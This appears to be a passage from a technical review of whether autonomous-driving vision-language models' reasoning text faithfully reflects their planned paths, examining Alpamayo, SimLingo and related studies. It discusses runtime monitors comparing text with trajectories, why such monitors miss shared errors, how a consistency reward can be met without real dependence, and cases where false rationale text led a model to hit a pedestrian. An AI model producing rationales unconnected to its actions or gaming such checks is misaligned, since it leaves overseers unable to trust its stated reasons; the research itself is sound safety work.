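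Foutter and colleagues had four people label the same 100 reasoning traces from a related dataset. Their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.475 on whether the scene description was grounded and 0.60 on whether the path carried out the stated manoeuvre. Many of these traces contained errors that the researchers had inserted on purpose, which are probably easier to spot than natural ones. Gemini matched the majority verdict in 87% to 95% of cases, about as well as another person would. But this means that a language model can reproduce people's judgements, including those they are unsure about.

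This much disagreement matters when the counts are small. If a second annotator changed the label of one of the two consistent but unsafe paths, the miss rate of the perfect check would fall from 22% to 11%. Claude Opus 5.5 made 9 errors in 100 pairs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 12, so changing a few debatable labels could reverse their order.

### Pedestrians that the text did not mention

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, replaced human annotators with keyword searches and simple geometric rules. They ran Alpamayo-R1 three times on each of 100 real driving clips, for 300 outputs, and concluded that its reasoning cannot be relied on for safety assurance. Their main results are a fidelity of 42.5% and 94 missed pedestrians, but the way they measured both makes the model look worse than the evidence supports.

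Their program searches each rationale for ten kinds of object and compares those it finds with automatic labels of the objects around the car. The score is the number of objects that appear in both the rationale and the labels, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose the model writes "keep distance to the lead vehicle" while another car drives in the next lane and a pedestrian walks along the pavement. The sentence is true and gives the relevant reason, but it scores 33% because it mentions only one of the three labelled objects. The average score was 35.3%.

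The rule therefore penalises brief text. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 to name only the causes that bear on its decision, not everything nearby, and simulator tests by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its text is selective in this way. The text mentioned a stopped car 10 to 20 metres ahead every time when the car blocked the lane, but only 57% of the time when the car was out of the way.

The count of missed pedestrians has the same problem. A pedestrian counts as relevant anywhere within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side. Someone on the pavement 25 metres behind the car therefore counts, although none of Alpamayo-R1's four default cameras, as NVIDIA lists them, faces backwards. According to the abstract, the 94 cases occurred in "one-third of pedestrian-relevant scenes", but 94 is a third of all 282 outputs with object labels, whether or not a pedestrian was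 present. With three outputs per clip, the cases could come from as few as 32 clips.

The concern behind the count is still reasonable. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulator, a pedestrian in the car's lane was the only important feature of the scene, and Alpamayo-R1 did not mention the pedestrian about a quarter of the time at 10 to 20 metres. This result is better evidence of dangerous omissions than the 94 cases, although the simulator's graphics were unfamiliar to the model.

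The keyword rules can also make the model look better than it is. Mayumu and colleagues found invented objects in only 8.9% of outputs and confirmed 98.1% of the lead vehicles the model mentioned. But they count any vehicle ahead of the car and within 4 metres to either side as a lead vehicle, and a car in the next lane is often that close. The rationale that Yu and colleagues rejected because the vehicle was in the next lane could pass this test. Yu and colleagues' annotators found grounding failures in 29% of Alpamayo 1.5's rationales, many of them about lanes, and a keyword search cannot check most such claims.

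### Stated stops and a fidelity of 42.5%

Mayumu and colleagues compared the stated action with the path using similar rules. They found that 37.9% of stated stops did not end in a stop, and they describe these as cases where the model continues instead. Their rule counts a stop only if the car's speed is below 0.5 metres per second at the end of the path. Alpamayo-R1 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, so a car that brakes from 15 metres per second at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared is still moving at 2.2 metres per second when the path ends. The rule would count this as a failure to stop, although the car is braking as it should. Some of the 37.9% may be real contradictions, but the published figures do not separate them from unfinished stops like this one.

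The 100% consistency scores that Mayumu and colleagues report for lane keeping and nudging are also doubtful. They conclude that the model handles sideways movement well but has trouble with speed. However, they publish rules for stopping, slowing and turning but none for keeping a lane or nudging, so it is unclear whether any path could have failed. In the newer Alpamayo 1.5, Manalu and colleagues found that the path stayed almost the same when the text changed from nudging right to nudging left.

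Their overall consistency score of 48.3% is lower than their scores for individual actions, which are 62.1% for stopping, 69.0% for slowing and 100% for lane keeping and nudging. An average can be lower than all of these only if other outputs score below 48.3%. They also classify 53.3% of outputs (160 of 300) as having low consistency but count only 78 mismatches. One possible explanation is that outputs in which the program recognised no action received a low score.

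The 42.5% is the average of the object score (35.3%) and the action score (49.6%). The action score measures agreement with the planned path, so the average is not the rate at which the text matches the scene, although the abstract describes it that way. Neither score is the percentage of statements that are true, so a model could write only true sentences and still score 42.5%.

Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of the picture. The path changed in 97.7% of 265 usable runs. In 38 of the 265 (14.3%), the rationale stayed the same. They call these silent failures because a monitor that reads only the text would not detect them. They do not report how large a change in the path had to be to count, or how often the path changes when the images do not. In 88 of the 100 original clips, changing only the random seed changed the rationale, so some of the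 changes after blurring may also be random.

Their mathematical definition of faithfulness has a more basic problem, because under it, dependence on the text is a fault. They write that a perfectly faithful model satisfies *I*(*R*; *T* | *X*) ≈ 0, which means that once the scene *X* is known, the rationale *R* gives no further information about the trajectory *T*. In the notation used earlier, this is *p*(*a* | *c*, *x*) = *p*(*a* | *x*) for every rationale the model might write. The image-driven model meets this condition because its path ignores its text, while the earlier model at the yellow light fails it because its path always follows the decision it wrote.

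Mayumu and colleagues report that outputs with fidelity below 50% had an average path error of 2.28 metres, compared with 1.69 metres for the others, and they call fidelity a predictive safety signal. However, crowded scenes could produce this difference even if the text and path were unrelated, because they contain more objects for a short rationale to omit and are harder to drive through. Foutter and colleagues used 200 samples to compare Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned a more accurate path even when an annotator judged its rationale to be equally good or worse.

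## Making the text and the trajectory agree

Yu and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5's path departed from the stated manoeuvre in 26 of 100 cases in which the rationale was sound. A monitor can flag such mismatches, but developers would prefer a model that rarely produces them. Some have built training data in which the correct path depends on the text, others reward the model when its text and path agree, and one group of robotics researchers discards actions that do not fit the text. These methods increase agreement, but few of the studies tested whether they also make the path depend on the text.

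### Many instructions for one scene

*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces one cause of the weak link between text and trajectory to the training data. A network trained on drives that were labelled with instructions after recording can work out the path from the image and ignore the words. For example, it can learn to brake at red lights from recordings of cars doing so, whether or not the label says "slow down".

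Renz and colleagues, who work at the self-driving company Wayve and the University of Tübingen, address this problem with Action Dreaming, which pairs the same image with several instructions, each with its own path. They recorded drives in CARLA and then computed what else the car could have done from the same moment. It could speed up, slow down, aim for a random speed of up to 35 metres per second, change lanes (even onto the pavement) or head for an object such as a traffic cone. A simple model of vehicle motion turns each option into a path. The other road users repeat their recorded movements, so the software can check for collisions without running the manoeuvre in the simulator.

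Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and the training data contains "speed up" and "slow down" equally often for this image. With an acceleration or deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, the correct position after two seconds is 25 metres ahead if the car speeds up and 15 if it slows down. A network that ignores the instruction will be off by at least 5 metres on average, while one that uses it can get both cases right. The instruction supplies one bit of information that the image lacks, as the decision did at the yellow light, but with instructions researchers can create this uncertainty in almost any scene.

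Renz and colleagues tested the model in a simulated town left out of the Action Dreaming training data. A lane change counted as a success if the path ended closer to the simulated lane change than to the recorded drive. For "slow down", the planned speeds had to fall steeply enough. These rules test whether the plan moved in the requested direction, which the ADE figures of Manalu and colleagues could not show. But they are lenient, since a path that goes slightly more than halfway into the next lane passes.

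Average success rose from 28.22% for a version trained only on CARLA's own navigation commands to 72.96% with Action Dreaming. The paper's table lists the first figure as 24.52%, which hardly affects the comparison. The weaker version followed instructions to speed up 56.45% of the time but instructions to change lanes only 3.23% of the time. The improvement is good evidence that the path depends on the instruction, because the image stays the same while the words and the path change.

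The other language tasks did not affect driving. On Bench2Drive, the model scored 84.67 without any language training. Training it on commentary, in which it states what the car should do and why, gave 84.55, and adding questions and answers gave 84.41. The full model with Action Dreaming scored 85.07. Renz and colleagues describe this as a slight improvement, but scores vary by about as much across the three training runs behind each figure.

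### Following an instruction and following one's own text

An instruction from a person is part of the input *x*, and Action Dreaming trains SimLingo's path to depend on it. The commentary is instead a rationale *c* that the model generates itself. The commentary labels come from the simulator's data and the rules of PDM-Lite, the program that drove the car, so they always fit both the scene and the recorded path. Training on them therefore does little to make the path depend on the commentary.

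A network that has learned to follow words in its prompt may also follow the words it has just written, but Renz and colleagues did not test this by replacing the commentary with false text. When they switched the commentary off while the car was driving, the score fell from 85.07 to 84.41, a difference they do not consider statistically significant. They suggest that the model needs training data designed for reasoning before it can benefit from its own text.

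SimLingo may also have learned to follow instructions only in a narrow sense. In CausalDriveBench, its path rarely changed in response to a written premise, such as a person stepping onto a crossing. A model can respond to the words "slow down" without working out that a described pedestrian is a reason to slow down.

Obeying every instruction would be dangerous, so Renz and colleagues added a switch to the prompt that sets whether the model must follow any instruction, including one to hit an object, or reject unsafe ones. Alpamayo 1.5 would have needed a similar ability to reject the false text about a clear road that led it to hit a pedestrian. But a model that can overrule its own text must let the images influence the car's path without going through the text, so it cannot be mechanistically faithful in the strict sense that Foutter and colleagues define.

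### Three rewards in Alpamayo-R1

NVIDIA rewards agreement directly. Supervised training shows the model matching pairs of text and path, but does not check whether the text and path it generates itself agree. *Alpamayo-R1* gives the example of a model that wrote that the car would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, while its path stopped and never moved off again. NVIDIA therefore adds reinforcement learning with GRPO and three rewards:

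- Reasoning quality: a large reasoning model compares the generated rationale with a reference rationale and scores its stated behaviour and causes from 0 to 5.
- Consistency: software converts the path into basic actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and uses rules to extract the intended action from the text. The reward is 1 if speed and steering both match, and otherwise 0. Text in which the software recognises no decision also gets 0.
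- Path quality: the score falls with distance from the recorded path, collisions and abrupt changes in acceleration.

For each scene, GRPO samples several pairs of text and path and gives pair *i* a weight that grows with its reward *r*ᵢ relative to the group average *r̄*:

weightᵢ = exp(*β*(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)) / Σⱼ exp(*β*(*r*ⱼ − *r̄*)).

If two of four pairs are consistent and *β* is 1, each consistent pair gets a weight of 37% and each inconsistent one 13%. Training then makes the pairs with higher weights more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting version.

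NVIDIA tested the rewards on a small model with 0.5 billion parameters. The table shows the results for the most likely of six outputs per scene.

| Training | ADE | Reasoning score (0–5) | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
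| Reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning raised its score from 3.1 to 4.5, but the paths became slightly less accurate and agreed with the text less often. This suggests that the paths did not follow the text closely, since better text should otherwise have produced better paths. The consistency reward reversed both declines, and the safety reward cut close encounters from 6.2% to 3.7%.

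The consistency score probably uses the same rules as the reward, so the increase from 0.62 to 0.85 mainly shows that the model learned to satisfy those rules. Yu and colleagues rebuilt the matching procedure and found that their version agreed poorly with human judgement. The reward also favours phrases that the software recognises, because unrecognised text scores zero.

Since the car follows the action expert's path, any agreement that the language model learns still has to carry over to the action expert.

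### How agreement can rise without dependence

Suppose a car can either stop or drive on. The model writes "stop" with probability *p*, and its path stops with the same probability, but neither affects the other. They agree when both stop or both drive on:

P(agreement) = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

At *p* = 0.745 this gives 0.62, the consistency score before reinforcement learning. At *p* = 0.918 it gives 0.85, the score with the consistency reward. A model could therefore make the same gain by choosing the more common decision in each scene more often, even if its text had no effect on its path. GRPO would encourage this because two outputs that both favour stopping match more often, and it gives matching pairs more weight.

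This calculation shows that the reward cannot distinguish a path that follows the text from text that describes what the car was going to do anyway. It does not show what happened in Alpamayo-R1, because real driving has more than two options and the text and path share the same images. The other two rewards could also raise agreement indirectly, since one moves the text towards the reference rationale and the other moves the path towards the recorded drive, which the rationale explains. The text and path can then come to agree even if neither affects the other.

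Only changing the text and observing the trajectory can distinguish these outcomes. Alpamayo 1.5 responds more strongly than Alpamayo-R1 to changes in the text's meaning. This is consistent with training having taught it some dependence on the text, but the two models also differ in other ways.

### The gain over a model without text

NVIDIA's main comparison with a trajectory-only model concerns an earlier stage of training. All the models in it started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same clips, but one learned to output only a path, another basic actions and a path, and the third a rationale and a path. The table gives the error of the best of six sampled paths, averaged over six seconds.

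| Test | Path only | Basic actions and path | Rationale and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out clips, no route, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.971 m | 0.988 m | 0.955 m |
| Held-out clips, no route, 3 billion parameters | 0.976 m | 0.927 m | 0.908 m |
| Held-out clips, with route, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.834 m | 0.821 m | 0.794 m |
| Challenging scenes, with route, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.994 m | 0.928 m | 0.868 m |

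The rationale helped in every test, by 1.6% in the first and almost 13% in the challenging scenes. In those scenes, the model that wrote basic actions without reasons achieved about half of that gain. Since only the best of six paths counts, a model can also improve its score by covering more possible manoeuvres, even if its most likely path is no better.

NVIDIA also compared the two models in closed loop, in 75 difficult scenarios. With the rationale, the car left the road in 11% of scenarios instead of 17%, or about 8 instead of 13. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which NVIDIA reports as a 25% reduction, although one percentage point is less than one scenario out of 75. The average distance between such events rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. When NVIDIA left out close encounters that were not the car's fault, this distance was almost the same for the two models, at 0.86 and 0.87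 kilometres.

These results suggest that training with rationales made the model drive better, especially in hard scenes. Like the results for EMMA and DriveMind, they cannot show whether the text determines the path. They also predate the consistency reward, so the reward cannot explain the gain.

### Which published models had the training

The name Alpamayo-R1 can mislead readers because the model NVIDIA released under it did not go through the reinforcement learning described in the paper, as Manalu and colleagues noted. The model has 10 billion parameters, and NVIDIA renamed it Alpamayo 1 in January 2026, according to the company's *Alpamayo 1*. Studies that used these weights, probably including the fog experiments of Priyadershi and Frtunikj, therefore tested a model that had never been rewarded for agreement between its text and its trajectory.

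The later models were also trained with reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026) describes the 10-billion-parameter model released on 19 March 2026 as "RL post-trained". NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* uses the same phrase for the 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super. The phrase alone does not establish that either model was trained with the three rewards in the proportions the paper tested. The 37% gain in consistency reported on Alpamayo 1.5's model card matches the rise from 0.62 to 0.85 in the earlier table, so it appears to come from the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

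### Better paths without better text

Foutter and colleagues ask whether reinforcement learning improves the reasoning along with the driving. They call reasoning functional if it improves performance. A rationale can be functional without being faithful, for instance if writing it gives the network more computation before planning.

The researchers compared an Alpamayo model from before reinforcement learning with one from after it, on 200 public validation samples. Both models received the same inputs, with no navigation instruction. An annotator looked at the image and both models' rationales, then judged whether the rationales differed in substance, whether each was grounded, and whether any change was an improvement. Separately, the researchers checked which model's path was closer to the recorded one, both sideways and along the road.

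Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the new rationale. But it also improved when the annotator preferred the old one, and when both rationales were ungrounded and about equally good. When the two rationales were similar, accuracy along the road improved by about the same amount whether or not the reasoning was grounded. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning quality and path accuracy weak and inconclusive, and suggest that the model may be producing the path without relying on its text.

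The comparison is compatible with that explanation but does not establish it. Both models could write "stop for the red light" while the later one brakes more smoothly and ends closer to the recorded position. The text does not specify how to brake, so the later model's path could improve in this way and still depend on the word "stop". Splitting 200 samples into six categories also leaves few cases in some of them.

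### A critic for each step of the reasoning

A check on the stated action alone would pass a rationale that invents a pedestrian and then stops for that pedestrian. Foutter and colleagues therefore built Pinocchio, a model that checks five links:

- whether the scene description fits the image;
- whether the justification follows from the scene description;
- whether the stated action follows from the justification;
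- whether the path carries out the stated action;
- whether the path fits the justification.

Pinocchio's training set has 40,000 examples, split equally among four sources: withheld annotations, a driving model's own outputs, examples with parts swapped between scenes, and examples that a language model had deliberately corrupted. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each link as consistent or inconsistent. On 250 held-out examples, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on the two labels, was 87%. It was weakest on the first two links, at 81% and 78%.

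The reward for a driving model combines path accuracy with the sum of the logarithms of Pinocchio's five probabilities. If Pinocchio assigns 90% to four links and 50% to the fifth, the sum is about −1.1. If the fifth drops to 10%, the sum is about −2.7. One low probability therefore lowers the reward a lot, even when the other four are high.

Foutter and colleagues trained a driving model with this reward and with four alternatives on about 100,000 scenes from the United States. They tested each version on about 20,000 scenes from Germany and used Gemini to judge consistency.

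| Reward | ADE | All links consistent | Scene text fits image | Path carries out stated action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% |
| Path accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% |
| Text that predicts the correct path | 5.55 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 51.6% |
| Counterfactual text swaps | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 73.4% |
| Comparison with reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
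| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% |

Rewarding path accuracy alone raised the share of fully consistent outputs from 27.7% to 43.4%, although this reward did not score the text. Agreement can therefore rise as a by-product of better driving, as the calculation with two independent outputs suggested. Pinocchio raised the share to 61.4%, but its path error was about 4% higher than with the accuracy reward. A reward that compares the text with reference reasoning, similar to NVIDIA's reasoning reward, did better on grounding.

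Pinocchio may have an advantage in this test because Gemini both labelled its training data and judged the results. A driving model trained to score well with Pinocchio is therefore partly trained to score well with Gemini.

The text-swap reward comes closest to training the model's path to depend on its text, because it scores reasoning through counterfactual interventions that swap in other texts from a store. Consistency was barely higher than with the accuracy reward. But Foutter and colleagues measured only consistency, so the table does not show whether the path became more dependent on the text.

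Foutter and colleagues also tested whether the training helped with unfamiliar dangers, using their 66 scenes with inserted hazards. The version trained with Pinocchio wrote an appropriate response in 18.2% of scenes and planned one in 31.8%. It recognised the hazard and responded for that reason in only 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as 1.6 times better, but the difference is five scenes against three. Given the 18.2% and 31.8% rates, the text and the path would both have been appropriate in about four scenes by chance, even if they were unrelated. Training on agreement seems to have created little or no link between this model's text and its path in these scenes.

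### Choosing the path that fits the text

A developer can also enforce agreement after training. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for tabletop robots. According to Foutter and colleagues, the method runs while the robot is operating and discards action sequences that do not fit the robot's textual plan.

Generating the extra candidates would take a car little time. On the hardware NVIDIA used for *Alpamayo-R1*, writing a 40-token rationale took 70 milliseconds and generating a path took 8.75, so the model could write one rationale and sample several paths for it. Judging the candidates would take longer, because the more accurate monitors that Yu and colleagues timed needed several seconds.

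Selection of this kind makes the car's action depend on the text even if the network's paths do not. Suppose the network proposes five paths at a red light, and four of them stop. If the text calls for a stop, the selector picks one of those four. If someone replaces the text with "the light is green, keep going", the selector picks the fifth, even though the proposed paths are the same. The selector can only choose among the proposed paths, so if all five stop, changing the text cannot make the car drive on.

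False text can make the selector choose a bad path that the network rarely proposes. If the model overlooks a pedestrian in its rationale and writes that the road is clear, the selector will favour the one path in five that does not brake, even though most of the proposed paths were safe. Yu and colleagues judged a third of the rationales in their dataset unreliable, so a selector would also need a way to reject bad text before choosing a path.

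## Whether the text can support a safety argument

A developer who wants to use rationales in a safety case first has to decide what the rationales are meant to prove. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments, where an argument is the rule that connects evidence to a claim. If the claim is that a car stops at red lights because it recognises them, and the evidence is a log of rationales, the argument has to be that each rationale correctly states why the car stopped.

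### Five uses and their premises

Rationales have at least five possible uses. Engineers can read them during development to find faults. Investigators can read them after a crash to explain it. A runtime monitor can compare them with the planned path or with other sensors. A developer can cite them to argue that a car that reasons well in tested scenes will also drive well in untested ones. A company can show them to passengers or regulators.

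These uses require different premises. Besides grounding, consistency and dependence, some need completeness, meaning that the rationale includes every cause that mattered to the plan. Some need the other premises to hold in rare, dangerous scenes, where accidents are most likely. Some also need stability, meaning that test results for one version of the model still hold for the next.

| Use | Grounding | Consistency | Dependence | Completeness | Rare dangerous scenes | Stability |
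|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in development | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Explaining an incident | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cross-checking at run time | Yes | No | No | For the hazard | Yes | Yes |
| Extrapolating to untested scenes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Informing passengers or regulators | Yes | Yes | If it gives the cause | If it gives the cause | Yes | Yes |

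Development needs none of the premises because engineers can follow up every suspicion with other tests. A false sentence is a useful finding, and so is a path that contradicts its text. In one case collected by Yu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 planned a left turn into the kerb that its rationale did not call for, so an engineer would know to look beyond the reasoning. For this use, a monitor can raise many false alarms. When Yu and colleagues set theirs to flag any agreement score below 5 out of 5, the versions with a judge caught 88.5% to 100% of the inconsistent plans, but only 30.5% to 45.5% of the alarms were correct. An engineer would have to review more than half of the plans, which is tedious but harmless.

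Reasoning text can explain an incident even if it describes the scene incorrectly. If a model writes that the road is clear, and that sentence causes the car to drive into an obstacle, the false sentence explains the crash.

The studies already described found failures of every premise. Alpamayo 1.5's rationales were often ungrounded, and even when a rationale was sound, the model's path often departed from it. ORION's path did not follow the meaning of its text. Alpamayo-R1's text sometimes left out a pedestrian in the car's lane, and Alpamayo 1.5 seldom wrote an appropriate response to an unusual hazard. The stability premise failed because the later version, Alpamayo 1.5, responded much more strongly to false text than Alpamayo-R1 did.

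### Why a cross-check can work without dependence

A runtime cross-check needs two outputs that tend to go wrong in different scenes. Suppose that in 100 scenes, a model's rationale is wrong in 10 and its path is wrong in 10. If the errors are unrelated, both are wrong in about one scene. In the other nine scenes with a wrong path, the rationale is right, so a monitor that compares the two can catch those bad paths. It will also raise false alarms in the nine scenes where only the rationale is wrong.

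If the path instead always follows the text, the same ten scenes have both a wrong rationale and a wrong path. The two agree in every scene, so the monitor catches none of the errors. A cross-check therefore doesn't need the path to depend on the text, and that dependence can make it useless. The image-driven model from the red-light example is a better candidate for such a monitor than the text-driven one, although its text is a worse explanation of its actions.

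This reverses the usual reading of the intervention results. Training the path to follow the text more closely makes the text a better explanation of the path, but it also removes some of the disagreements that a monitor could have detected. NVIDIA has mentioned run-time safety checks as a use for the text and has also trained for agreement between text and path. These two aims are compatible only if the training removes disagreements more often by correcting bad paths than by making paths follow bad text.

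### Explaining a crash

The reasoning text can explain an incident only if the car's actions depend on it. Suppose a car hits a trailer parked in its lane, and the log contains the rationale "Keep speed because the lane is clear". An investigator might conclude that the model failed to recognise the trailer, and the developer might retrain it on images of trailers. But if the model's planned path only continued the car's recent motion, the retrained model would still hit the trailer, even while describing it correctly.

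A developer can distinguish these cases with a replay, but not from the log. If the camera images, ego history and random seed were saved, the developer can replace the rationale with "Stop for the trailer blocking the lane" and decode the path again. The controls from the intervention studies apply here too. Re-inserting the original rationale should reproduce the crash, and paraphrasing it should change little. If these controls hold and the path decoded from the replacement rationale stops short of the trailer, the false rationale contributed to the crash.

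If the path still hits the trailer, the result is harder to interpret. The images may have led the network to drive on independently of the text, so that the false text and the missed trailer were each enough to cause the crash, and correcting only one would not prevent it. Editing the images as well, for example by replacing the trailer with one the model is known to recognise, could help separate the two causes.

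A replay of a single crash is more relevant to investigating it than an average over many scenes. Manalu and colleagues measured a modest average effect of false text on Alpamayo 1.5, but in simulator tests, Nguyen and colleagues found scenes in which the text determined whether the car hit a pedestrian. An investigator needs to know whether the text determined what the car did in the crash. Only someone with the model's weights and the saved input can find out, so a regulator that receives only the text has to rely on the developer.

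### Extending good behaviour to untested scenes

The most ambitious use of the reasoning text is to argue from tested scenes to untested ones, which requires every premise. If a car passes 3,000 test scenes at pedestrian crossings without a failure, a standard statistical rule puts the failure rate in such scenes below 3/3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That bound does not apply to a different kind of scene, such as a carnival procession on the road. A developer could try to extend the argument by using the reasoning text as evidence that the car yields at crossings because it recognises people in the road, and so will recognise them in a procession too.

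That argument works only if the text is right in the new scene and the path follows it. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 gave sound rationales in 100 of 150 cases, and its path followed the rationale in 74 of those, so both conditions held in 49% of cases. Yet 133 of the 150 paths were safe. The model therefore often drove safely when its rationale was unsound or its path did not follow it, so much of its safe driving must come from something other than sound text. This makes evidence that the text handles new scenes well only weak evidence that the driving will, and no evidence if the decoupling hypothesis of Song and colleagues holds for the model.

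The text also tends to be less accurate in rare scenes, where a safety argument most depends on it. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, fine-tuned a general vision-language model to list facts about each scene, including the free distance to the first point where the car must stop. The stated distance was within 2 metres of the true one in about nine out of ten groups of common scenes, but in only about half of the groups of rare scenes.

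### A pedestrian missing from both outputs

A cross-check between the text and the planned path can't detect errors that affect both in the same way, and in most driving VLAs both rely on the same processing of the camera images. In Alpamayo-R1, for example, the action expert works from vectors that the language model computed from the images. If this shared processing misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, the model may write "Keep speed because the lane is clear" and plan to keep its speed. The monitor would then raise no alarm because the text and the path agree.

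Reliability engineers call an error that affects both the text and the path a common-cause failure, and comparing the two cannot detect it. Suppose a car would make 20 dangerous plans in a thousand drives, 10 because the vision system missed something and 10 because the planner mishandled a correctly seen scene. Even a perfect comparison of text and path would catch only the planner's 10, so it could at most halve the number of dangerous plans. In general, if a share *s* of dangerous plans comes from shared errors, comparison can reduce the number of dangerous plans by at most a factor of 1/*s*.

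A monitor can compare the text with the output of a separate sensor, such as a radar or lidar unit with its own detection software, and raise an alarm if that sensor detects a person in the lane while the rationale describes the lane as clear. But the separate detector could catch this error without the text, because software can check directly whether the planned path runs into the detected person.

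The text helps more with errors of meaning. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that distance and speed monitors are not designed to detect a misread direction or an invented object. For example, Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for imaginary speed bumps and animals in the simulator. A distance monitor would not flag a car standing still on an empty road, but a program that looks for the speed bump named in the rationale could find that there is none.

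Another reply is that the text and the path share less than the architecture suggests. Manalu and colleagues removed objects from the images and found that the rationale stopped citing them while the path sometimes stayed the same. *ReactBench-AD* attributes most of the Alpamayo models' failures to the step after the reasoning, and comparing the text with the path can in principle detect errors made in that step. The size of *s* therefore has to be measured, and it probably differs between a foggy night and a clear day at a complicated junction.

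Using separate networks can also reduce *s*. Jain and colleagues use one network to write the facts and another to plan the path, so a weakness in one network's training need not appear in the other. Both still receive images from the front camera, so mud on its lens could affect both.

### Obeying the text or ignoring it

If a planner's actions don't depend on its reasoning text, the text can't explain them, but a planner that follows the text also repeats its errors. In tests by Jain and colleagues on real camera images, a fine-tuned model recognised 65% of the red lights before a last round of training aimed at its most frequent errors. Suppose that a planner would run 10 out of 1,000 red lights without following its text. If it followed text of this quality, it would run the 350 that the text missed.

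A middle course is to let the text make the plan more cautious but never less cautious. The car would then stop if the text reported a red light, but a reported green light couldn't override the planner's decision to stop. If the text's errors are unrelated to the planner's, the text catches 65% of the 10 lights that the planner would have run, which leaves 3.5. If the text also misses all 10, the car still runs them. The car would also make needless stops, because only 77% of the model's statements about red lights were correct, so 650 correct ones would come with about 190 false ones.

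Under such a rule, the text that falsely described the road as clear and led Alpamayo 1.5 to hit a pedestrian would have had no effect. But the rule makes the text a safety layer rather than an explanation of the car's actions, because the planner chooses the path on other grounds when the rationale gives no reason for more caution.

Jain and colleagues, who work at CARIAD, the Volkswagen Group's software company, and at two German universities of applied sciences, built a system close to this idea. They froze Drive-JEPA, an end-to-end planner that proposes 32 candidate paths and scores them. A separate program compares each path with the fact sheet and rejects it if it does any of the following:

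- leaves the stated free width of the road by more than half a metre;
- comes within half a metre of a stated road user, whom the program moves forward at the stated speed;
- enters a lane that the sheet lists as oncoming;
- crosses the stop line of a stated red light;
- goes more than 3 metres beyond the stated free distance.

The planner then takes the surviving path it ranks highest, or its original choice if none survives. Every change to the path is therefore based on a specific stated fact, and a reviewer can check that fact against the map and decide whether the change was justified. The changes that the program makes depend on the stated facts by design, so no intervention experiment is needed to establish this.

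On navhard, a demanding test set from the NAVSIM benchmark, the check raised the planner's score from 41.2 to 43.6. To test whether the facts caused the gain, Jain and colleagues built a control that switched the same frames to the planner's next-best path without using any facts. The check beat this control by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.1 to +4.2, so the facts may have added nothing. With exact facts taken from the map and annotations, the margin over the matching control was 3.6 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.6. Accurate facts could therefore improve the planner's driving, but the experiment does not show that this model's facts were accurate enough.

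The audit trail shows where the facts were wrong. The check changed 1,221 of 5,912 frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated fact in 40% of them, or about 490. In the remaining 730 or so, the simulator did not confirm the recorded reason. The check left nearly four-fifths of all frames unchanged. In those frames the planner chose the path itself, and the fact sheet does not explain its choice.

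Jain and colleagues conclude that, in a safety case, the audit trail supports evidence that the facts are right but cannot replace it. A fact that the model misses changes nothing and leaves no entry for a reviewer to find. On real images, the model described a required stop as clear in one scene out of five. The sheet also has a fixed list of entries, so a hazard outside the list, such as smoke across the road, can't affect the path.

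They also fed the same facts to two learned components. One re-ranked the candidate paths, and it changed its choice in more than a third of the frames when the researchers removed the facts. But it scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them, a difference within the margin of error, and nobody could tell which fact had influenced which choice. Both components scored below the original planner even without the facts, so a better design might make more use of them.

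Caution can also lower scores in ordinary driving. In a stronger version of the system, Jain and colleagues used only the free distance, as an upper limit on how far the path could go. This raised the score on navhard by 0.3 points, within noise, and lowered it by 2.0 points on the more ordinary scenes of navtest. Within navtest, the limit raised the score by 3.7 points on the 344 scenes where the frozen planner failed a basic safety check and lowered it by 2.1 on the rest. On those 344 scenes, facts taken from unrelated scenes did about as well as the model's own. The gain seems to have come from braking earlier, whether or not the stated reason was true.

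### What a perfect consistency check would gain

The benchmark by Yu and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how much safety a text-based monitor could add. Of the 100 plans with a sound rationale, 9 were unsafe, and a perfect consistency check would catch 7 of them. If the car switched to a safe fallback after every alarm, the number of unsafe plans would fall from 9 to 2, a factor of 4.5.

Nine cases are too few to estimate this factor precisely. Wilson's method, an approximation that works reasonably well for small samples, gives a 95% interval for the catch rate of about 45% to 94%, and the exact method used earlier gives 40% to 97%. A catch rate of 45% would reduce unsafe plans only 1.8-fold, and 94% would reduce them 16-fold. In the separate set of hazardous scenes, the check would catch 10 out of 15, a threefold reduction.

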